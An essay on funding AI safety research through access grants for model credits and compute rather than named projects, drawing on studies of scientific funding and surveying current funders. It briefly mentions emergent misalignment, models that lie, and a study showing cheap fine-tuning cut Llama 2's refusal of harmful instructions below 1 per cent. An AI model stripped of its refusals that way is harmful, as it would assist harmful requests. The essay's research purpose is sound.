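The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is an American charity that appoints biomedical scientists as investigators for several years and lets them choose their own research. It tolerates early failure and judges investigators on long-term results. Project grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and goals set in advance, and are harder to renew after a failure.

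Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. A simple comparison would be unfair, because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's probability of appointment from their career and publication record, and used it to weight the comparison group. In a common version of this method, a scientist with probability *p* who wasn't appointed gets a weight of

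*p* / (1 − *p*)

A scientist with an even chance of appointment counts fully, while one with a 10 per cent chance counts about a ninth as much. The weighted group then resembles the HHMI investigators on every factor used to estimate those chances. The study also compares changes in each scientist's output over time, which removes fixed differences in ability between the two groups.

They estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

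The number of failed papers rose in about the same proportion as the total number of papers, so the share that failed hardly changed, while the share that reached the top 1 per cent rose by about 40 per cent. The investigators' move towards new topics is better evidence of exploration than the extra failures, which are often taken as a sign that they took more risks. None of these figures include experiments that failed too badly to be published, which might be common among people who take real risks.

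Weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers can measure. HHMI's reviewers may have recognised promising unpublished work or unusual ambition, and scientists with those qualities might have done better than their peers even without the appointment. Adjusting for past output doesn't help if a scientist was about to improve. An HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from freedom. Choosing at random among the finalists would deal with the selection problem, but separating the effect of freedom from that of money would require giving both groups the same budget.

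Azoulay emphasises security. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," he told MIT News. Even if nobody dictates which prompts to send, a researcher with $1,000 in API credits that expire after a year has much less room for failure than a scientist with several years of funding.

### Broad access and freedom for chosen people

These studies test two different policies, though all of them may be cited in favour of funding access over projects. The mouse agreements and the Landsat reform made a tool available to many people without anyone judging who deserved it, which can bring in people no committee would have chosen. HHMI gives freedom and money to a small number of already successful scientists, so that they have time to pursue a difficult idea.

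The theory behind the mouse study explains why the two policies might work better together. Suppose that an academic wants to take the obvious next step in their current line of research with probability *α*, and otherwise prefers to do something else. If tools and ideas are open, there is a chance *φ* that this "something else" is the next step in another line of research, which nobody else is taking. Let *p* be the probability that a step succeeds, Π the value of success and *w* the scientist's wage. The expected value of employing the scientist is then

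[*α* + (1 − *α*)*φ*] *p*Π − *w*

If *α* is 0.6 and *φ* rises from 0 to 0.5, the scientist's chance of taking a useful step rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But if an employer or funder insists on the obvious next step, *α* is effectively 1 and a higher *φ* makes no difference. In this model, part of the benefit of open tools depends on researchers being free to change direction.

The mouse data don't test that claim. At least 97.5 per cent of the citing papers had an author at a public institution, which left too few purely commercial teams for a useful comparison. The claim is still a good reason to doubt that API credits tied to a fixed plan would have the same effect as the mouse agreements, since the academics who got the mice could use them for nearly any non-commercial biomedical research.

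### Where the comparison with AI models holds and fails

A language model, like an engineered mouse, is a general tool that is expensive to create and useful for research its makers never thought of. In both cases, a company controls access and has commercial reasons to limit it. DuPont's experience suggests that a company can relax its terms for academics without giving up its business. DuPont vice president David Block told The Scientist that the Cre-lox agreement made an important invention available to academics for free while preserving reasonable commercial rights.

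Prompting a public AI model resembles buying a Landsat image, because the main obstacle is usually the price. Fine-tuning the strongest closed models is more like using Cre-lox mice before 1998, when most academics couldn't easily get them. The estimated effect was larger for Cre-lox than for Onco mice, which were easier to obtain. This is only slight evidence that removing a barrier matters more than lowering a price, because the estimate rests on just 28 articles. NIH also negotiated better terms with the owner of the mice instead of buying them for researchers, whereas a funder who only pays for credits would leave the terms of access unchanged.

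A major difference is that a laboratory can breed a mouse strain for decades, whereas GPT-5 will have been available for only about 16 months when OpenAI retires it. The largest increase in citations came more than four years after the mouse agreements. AI researchers publish faster than biologists, and they can take an idea from one model to the next, as they did with emergent misalignment. But they may have to repeat much of the work to check whether an old result holds for the new model.

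Owners can also change closed models without notice after researchers have started using them. DuPont couldn't alter a mouse in someone else's laboratory, and a saved satellite image stays the same. Open-weight models avoid both problems, so they are more like the mice.

Scientists can also share mice and images cheaply. One laboratory can breed mice for another, and after 1995 any number of researchers could use a single purchased image. But every new answer from a closed model uses computing power that someone must pay for, so free access for all academics would be a continuing expense. Researchers can share the answers they have collected, as the AI Village does with its records, but colleagues can't use these to try a different prompt.

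Broad access to AI models also carries different risks. Few people could do much harm with a laboratory mouse or a picture of a glacier, but developers have found that their strongest models could help with serious cyberattacks. The economic studies measure the benefits of letting in newcomers without vetting them, but do not estimate the potential harm from misuse.

The most important difference for research on model behaviour is that researchers are studying the tool owner's own product. DuPont had little reason to care which gene caused a tumour, and a finding about deforestation didn't embarrass Landsat's operators. But an AI developer could lose customers or attract regulators' attention if a researcher finds that its model lies or gives dangerous advice, which is one reason to worry when developers choose who gets free credits.

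## Buying access and compute instead of funding named projects

Several large funders of AI safety research already pay for API credits and computing time, but almost always for a project they have approved. This is awkward for researchers who want to run many small experiments and follow up on odd results.

### What funders offer now

Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives more money to AI safety than anyone else. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an August 2026 digest that relies partly on guesses, puts its giving at $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research, but in early 2025 it invited applications for technical work in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months. One type of grant paid only for research expenses such as API use and cloud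 computing, and Coefficient expected to decide faster on some of these.

The call listed 21 research areas. One was "black-box LLM psychology", which includes questions such as which rules AI agents readily break, and is close to exploratory work on behaviour. Applicants still had to describe a project, first in 300 words and then, if invited, with a research plan and a budget. *Event Recap* (March 2026), by Ohio State's data institute TDAI, listed two Coefficient programmes in this field with rolling applications, one supporting capacity building and the other helping people move into AI safety careers.

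The UK AI Security Institute attaches more conditions to grants from its Alignment Project. In the first round, it chose 60 of more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project. Recipients could also get cloud computing and API credits, and the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services.

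Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants listed their deliverables with a timeline. The institute pays monthly in arrears once it receives reports on agreed milestones, and at the end checks whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes. It planned a second round for summer 2026, but has since written on its applicant page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

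Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers its grantees GPUs, API credits and help from software engineers. It also publishes common reasons proposals fail, including vague methods (its example is "we will explore…") and not saying what would be learned if the project didn't succeed. Its advice is sensible for proposals to test a hypothesis, but an honest plan for exploratory work might well not meet these standards.

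The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a cluster of 256 GPUs for outside researchers. CAIS doesn't limit how many GPU-hours an approved project can use, so researchers can try anything within that project. A new project needs new approval, and CAIS suspends people who use the cluster for work outside the approved directions. In September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety, according to its *Compute Cluster* page.

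Public schemes offer far more computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on computers owned by government agencies and companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and announced an operations centre for it in September 2026. The grants website Granted describes two tiers in the pilot scheme. A start-up allocation lasts up to three months, and reviewers decide within two weeks. A full allocation lasts 12 months and goes through a monthly review. Researchers must publish their results, and NAIRR posts a summary of each project online, according to Granted's article *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*.

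In Britain, the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) allocates time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The smallest request in UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) was 50,000 GPU-hours, more than four times what Nief and colleagues used for about 10,000 experiments on subliminal learning. UKRI gave priority to subjects such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research, and applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and needed more. A psychologist who wanted 200 GPU-hours to study a chatbot's unusual behaviour would have had no obvious way to apply.

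Small and early projects have fewer options. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. Its replacement, described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, starts with about $1 million and aims to be fast and tolerant of failure. Applications are always open, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

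| Programme | What it offers | Use of the access | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | Tied to a proposal, except in general support for organisations | Closed |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, with credits | Tied to a project and its milestones | Closed |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, with computing time and credits | Tied to a project | Closed |
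| CAIS cluster | GPU time | Free within an approved project | Restricted when last reported |
| NAIRR | Computing time for up to 3 or 12 months | Tied to a project | Rolling applications |
| UKRI, 2026 call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, no cash | Tied to a project | Closed |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Depends on the grant | Open |

General support comes closest to a real access grant, since an organisation that receives it can usually decide what to run. But it goes to established groups. An individual without an organisation would mostly have to rely on developers' credits, usually limited to $1,000, or on a small grant from a fund such as the last one in the table.

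### What each instrument would change

Funders could buy access in several forms, and each one removes different limits.

| Instrument | What it lifts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted credits | The price of prompting public models | Safeguards, retirement and the loss of fine-tuning |
| Pooled processors | The cost of hardware for open models | All limits on closed models |
| Hosted fine-tuning accounts | The hardware and engineering needed to train large open models | Limits on closed models, and usually on seeing activations |
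| Maintained copies of open models | Retirement, silent changes and the memory needed to load a model | The gap between open and closed models |
| A negotiating organisation | Possibly safeguards, withheld versions and the loss of fine-tuning | The price, and the developer's right to refuse |
| A funder-owned data centre | The cost of hardware, and possibly the withholding of models | Government restrictions on a model's release |

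Credits are the simplest to provide. A funder can open an account with each developer, pay the ordinary price and give every researcher a spending limit. The developer then doesn't choose who gets the credits, and researchers can move to another company's model if the first one refuses their requests. However, researchers are still bound by the developers' usage policies and can use only the model versions that ordinary customers can buy.

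Pooled GPUs suit exploratory work on open models because each experiment needs many GPUs for a short time. Fully fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model, for example, can take eight GPUs for two hours. A thousand such sessions would take up only about two GPUs' worth of time over a year, but a researcher with just two GPUs couldn't run even one of them. Queues are the main drawback. On the CAIS cluster, the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and CAIS warns that reserving any GPUs can be impossible before conference deadlines. A pool for exploratory work could keep one server free for short jobs.

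With hosted fine-tuning accounts, researchers don't have to manage GPUs. These accounts are probably the best value for someone looking for another effect like emergent misalignment in open models, since one training run on the insecure-code examples would cost about $9 at the illustrative price. Funders can't restore the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing, but they could pay groups that already have fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 models to collect large sets of answers from those models before OpenAI retires them.

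A shared service could also keep large open models running and let researchers see their activations, so that researchers don't each have to load their own copy. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one such project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let American researchers study the computations inside large language models. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, keeping a compressed trillion-parameter model loaded on eight GPUs all year costs about $175,000, or $1,750 each if 100 researchers share it. A shared service could also load older models and base models on certain days, so that researchers could repeat an experiment years later.

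The remaining two instruments concern models that money alone can't buy access to. In July 2026 Cleo Nardo, whose earlier essay set out five causes of the model access gap, published a list of possible remedies. One was an organisation that would negotiate with developers on behalf of outside researchers. At present, as Nardo understands it, a developer's employee who wants to give an outsider special access has to arrange it case by case. A professional negotiator would learn each company's policies and know whom to ask, and small groups would know whom to contact. Nardo thought this might be excessive for now, and noted that people who could staff it well would have other valuable work to do.

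Some researchers have gained access through personal connections. The Future of Life Institute lists Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, as having received employee-level access from Anthropic. Greenblatt has proposed a class of "pseudo-employees" who would have such access but no shares in the company. Such arrangements don't help a researcher who knows nobody at a developer, or one whose work the developer would rather not see published. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a programme with an independent mediator, which could reduce the second problem if the mediator, not the company, picked the researchers.

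Negotiating access may also get easier. According to one reply to *Model access for third-parties*, AI companies will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if some of their own employees can't be trusted. They would then build fine-tuning services that leak fewer secrets and resist misuse. Opening these services to a limited number of outsiders would add little cost or risk. Still, according to the same reply, none of this guarantees access.

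Nardo's most ambitious proposal was to buy a data centre. Its owners would let a developer use, say, a billion dollars' worth of computing capacity if the developer gave outside researchers access to its best internal models. Nardo thought this remedy was the most likely to last, presumably because a developer that broke the agreement would lose computing capacity it needed. Nardo also suggested owning the GPUs outright, since a supplier might back out of a contract.

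A billion dollars is about as much as Coefficient is expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Researchers who study model behaviour could use only a small part of such a data centre, so the case for it rests mainly on bargaining power. That power would disappear if the developer already had enough computing capacity or if a government prohibited the deal. The owners could then rent out the GPUs or use them for research, so the money wouldn't be lost. But if the deal worked, a safety funder would be helping an AI company train or run more models, which many of its donors might oppose.

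### When credits help and when salaries help

A researcher with an access budget *A*, whose trials cost *c* each, can afford *A*/*c* trials. If they have *H* hours and each trial takes *h* hours, they have time for *H*/*h*. The number they actually run is the smaller of the two:

*N* = min(*A*/*c*, *H*/*h*)

If each trial has an independent chance *p* of producing a notable finding, the chance of at least one is

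*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each trial costs $50 and takes eight hours, the researcher's time costs $50 an hour, and *p* is 2 per cent.

| What the researcher has | Trials they can afford | Trials they have time for | *N* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in credits and 400 hours | 20 | 50 | 20 | 33% |
| The same plus $1,500 in credits | 50 | 50 | 50 | 64% |
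| The same plus $20,000 in credits | 420 | 50 | 50 | 64% |
| The same plus 400 hours ($20,000 in salary) | 20 | 100 | 20 | 33% |
| The same plus $4,000 in credits and 400 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87% |

The first $1,500 in extra credits almost doubles the chance of a finding, and the next $18,500 doesn't raise it further. Without extra credits, a $20,000 salary doesn't help either, because the researcher has already run out of them.

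If the funder pays for both, the best plan is to let the credits and the hours run out together. With an hourly wage *w*, each trial costs the funder *c* + *wh*, and the share of the money that should go to access is

*c* / (*c* + *wh*)

Here that share is 11 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent for the $9 fine-tuning run and rises to 80 per cent for a study with 200 long agent runs, which costs about $1,600. If a university already pays the researcher's salary, *w* is zero for the funder and all the money should go to access. Access grants therefore make most sense for academics and students with their own income, and for anyone whose experiments are expensive. An independent researcher who does cheap experiments mainly needs a salary.

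If a coding agent set up the experiments and cut *h* from eight hours to two, the access share would rise from 11 to 33 per cent, even before counting the agent's own tokens. Anthropic's fellowships in AI safety are already weighted towards access. According to Granted, they include a weekly stipend and about $60,000 in computing power over four months.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for everyone, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that half of all researchers have a 4 per cent chance of a finding per trial, the other half have none, and nobody can tell which are which. One researcher with 50 trials then has a 44 per cent chance of a finding. If ten researchers have five trials each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62 per cent. This favours many small allowances, though the advantage shrinks if each newcomer has to spend their first few trials learning how to do the work.

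### Arguments for access grants

The main argument for buying access and compute instead of funding named projects is that nobody can write a proposal for an unplanned finding such as emergent misalignment. EA Funds makes a similar point about grants in general, saying it expects many of its best ones to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

Applying for a grant can also cost more than the experiments it would fund. About 7.5 per cent of applications to the Alignment Project succeeded. If each application takes ten hours to write and applicants' time is worth $50 an hour, they collectively spend about $6,700 worth of time for every grant awarded. That is around 1 per cent of a typical Alignment Project grant, but nearly seven times the value of a $1,000 allowance. Small grants are therefore worthwhile only if the application form is short and most eligible people succeed.

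Small grants can be made without a large staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 grants by Coefficient in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and 70 staff for this work. Manifund, a platform where selected individuals can award money on their own judgement, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, some of them within days, with one full-time employee. The figures are rough, and the two funders do different jobs because a $1.8 million grant deserves more scrutiny.

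Fast funding matters more in this field than in most because some models are available only briefly. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on full proposals within about two months. Applicants to the Alignment Project's first round, which opened on 30 July 2025, were due to hear back in November and then still had to sign an agreement. A researcher who waits four months for money loses a quarter of the time available to study a model as short-lived as GPT-5.

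### Arguments for project grants

Reviewers might be able to tell good researchers from bad ones. When *p* is small, the chance of a finding is roughly *Np*. If reviewing takes up a third of the budget, *N* falls by a third, and to break even the reviewers have to pick people whose *p* is at least 50 per cent above average. They may well manage this when they know an applicant's earlier work, but it seems much harder when they have to judge which unusual idea will produce a finding.

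Researchers on an approved project can evidently still find something unexpected if the funder defines the project broadly and doesn't limit the number of experiments. In one paper from the CAIS cluster, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that "B is A". CAIS describes this as a "surprising failure of generalization". The team included Owain Evans, who later led the work on emergent misalignment. How broadly the approval is worded may matter more than whether the money is officially for a project or for access.

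Some studies need a large sum for one purpose. Geodesic's comparison needed several full pretraining runs at about $50,000 each. Fifty researchers with $1,000 each couldn't have paid for one of those runs without pooling their money. Reviewers can also check the plan for a controlled study of this kind in advance, for example to see whether it includes the right comparison models.

Funders, especially public ones, also have to account for their money, and milestones and reports make it easier to notice when a researcher has stopped working. When a funder buys access, billing records can provide some of the same information, since they show how many requests each researcher sent, to which model and when. They don't show whether the experiments were any good, but milestone reports don't necessarily show that either.

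Credits don't cover a researcher's living costs. EA Funds warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a safer job or a PhD instead. In a field where much of the work happens outside universities, a funder that switched entirely from salaries to access would mostly help people who already have an income. Economists found that more newcomers took part when access to engineered mice and satellite images improved, and such a switch would undermine that benefit.

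### Objections to access grants

Many recipients would find nothing, but the loss is limited, since 100 allowances of $1,000 cost less than one grant at the upper end of the Transformative AI Fund's usual range. A funder that holds the money in its own account and lets researchers draw on it also keeps whatever they don't use. Appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute led to more failed papers as well as more highly cited ones, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a programme is failing.

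When credits have an expiry date, people feel pressure to spend them on experiments they don't care about, and those who wait for a better idea may lose them. The problem comes from how developers issue credits, and a funder can avoid it by paying the bills as they arrive. If the funder must accept donated credits, it can pool them and use the oldest first.

Dependence on the companies under study is harder to avoid. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also members of the coalition. The first-round guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. There is no evidence that a company used this power to keep out unwelcome research, but one could have. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had given nothing to AI safety by the end of 2025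 and may give $250 million in 2026, by the *Bulletin*'s estimate. As companies give more, large programmes without company money will become harder to find.

An independent funder can buy credits at the normal price, choose the recipients itself and spread the money over several developers and open models. But it can't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes researchers who must wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk breaking company policy. It also reports that OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, so outside pressure can improve the terms. A large funder that buys credits for hundreds of researchers would probably have more influence than any of them alone.

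False positives are a more serious problem, because many small trials produce many positive results by chance. Suppose 300 researchers each run 20 trials, and one trial in 500 has a real effect to find. That makes 12 real effects in 6,000 trials. With the usual 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the researchers would report about 10 real effects and 299 false ones. If everyone retested their positive results with fresh data, about 8 real effects and 15 false ones would remain. A second retest, by an independent team, would leave about 6 real effects and 1 false one.

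The problem may be milder in practice, because researchers tend to follow up large and strange effects instead of everything that crosses a threshold. It could also be worse. The calculation assumes that fresh data removes lucky results, but a flaw in the experiment, such as a biased judging model, would persist however often the same setup was rerun. An independent team should therefore use its own prompts and judging model.

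People could also misuse the access. Pranav Gade and colleagues, who used the CAIS cluster, showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. A small allowance would cover that, but so would an ordinary person's savings, and anyone can download the model, so an allowance for open models adds little to the risk. For closed models, the developer's safeguards still apply. A funder that had negotiated access to models without safeguards would need to be more careful and to vet the researchers.

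### Mixed designs

NAIRR's two tiers already resemble a mixed design, since researchers can use results from a start-up allocation to apply for a full one. A funder of behavioural research could go further by attaching almost no conditions to the first stage and spending most of the money on confirming and explaining what people find. The $1 million budget below is invented.

| Stage | Number | Size of each | Total |
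|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowances for any experiment in the field | 300 | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Replication by an independent team | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Larger studies with salaries | 3 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Administration and record-keeping | | | $50,000 |

The 20 replication grants roughly match the 23 results that would hold up when first repeated in the example above. To get one, a researcher would have to share their prompts, training data and raw answers. Ordinary project grants would fund the larger studies, once there is a finding with a hypothesis to test. At that stage it makes sense to ask, as Schmidt Sciences does, about methods and what a failure would teach.

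Top-ups should be fast. A researcher who has just seen a fine-tuned model rate itself 40 out of 100 for alignment needs a few hundred dollars that week to investigate. The funder could approve such requests within two days, based only on the odd result, and limit each researcher to two or three a year.

If more than 300 people applied for allowances, the funder could draw lots among those who met basic conditions. UKRI has set a precedent, although for much larger awards. Its applicants review each other's proposals, which then fall into three tiers, and UKRI can use partial randomisation to choose among proposals in the top two tiers.

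A lottery also lets the funder test whether the allowances work. People who lose the draw should be similar on average to those who win, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the money. The studies of mice and of Howard Hughes investigators had to approximate this comparison with statistical adjustments. If 10 per cent of the winners and 4 per cent of the losers later reported a finding that others confirmed, the funder would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Allowances for 280 winners would cost $280,000, which any of the larger funders could afford.

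The comparison works only if the funder follows up unsuccessful applicants as carefully as successful ones. The funder should also record every trial, including those that found nothing, because a result that took 200 attempts deserves more suspicion than one that took three. Before each trial, researchers could write one sentence about what they expect, so that the funder can later count how many findings were unplanned.

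Records of time and spending would show whether researchers are short of credits or time. If most use up their credits in the first month and ask for more, the allowances are too small. If most finish the year with half their credits unspent, they probably lack time, and the funder should move money from credits to salaries. The funder should also log the experiments that researchers wanted to run but couldn't, and why, such as a retired model, a refused request or the lack of a fine-tuning service. A negotiator could then show developers which restrictions stop the most research.
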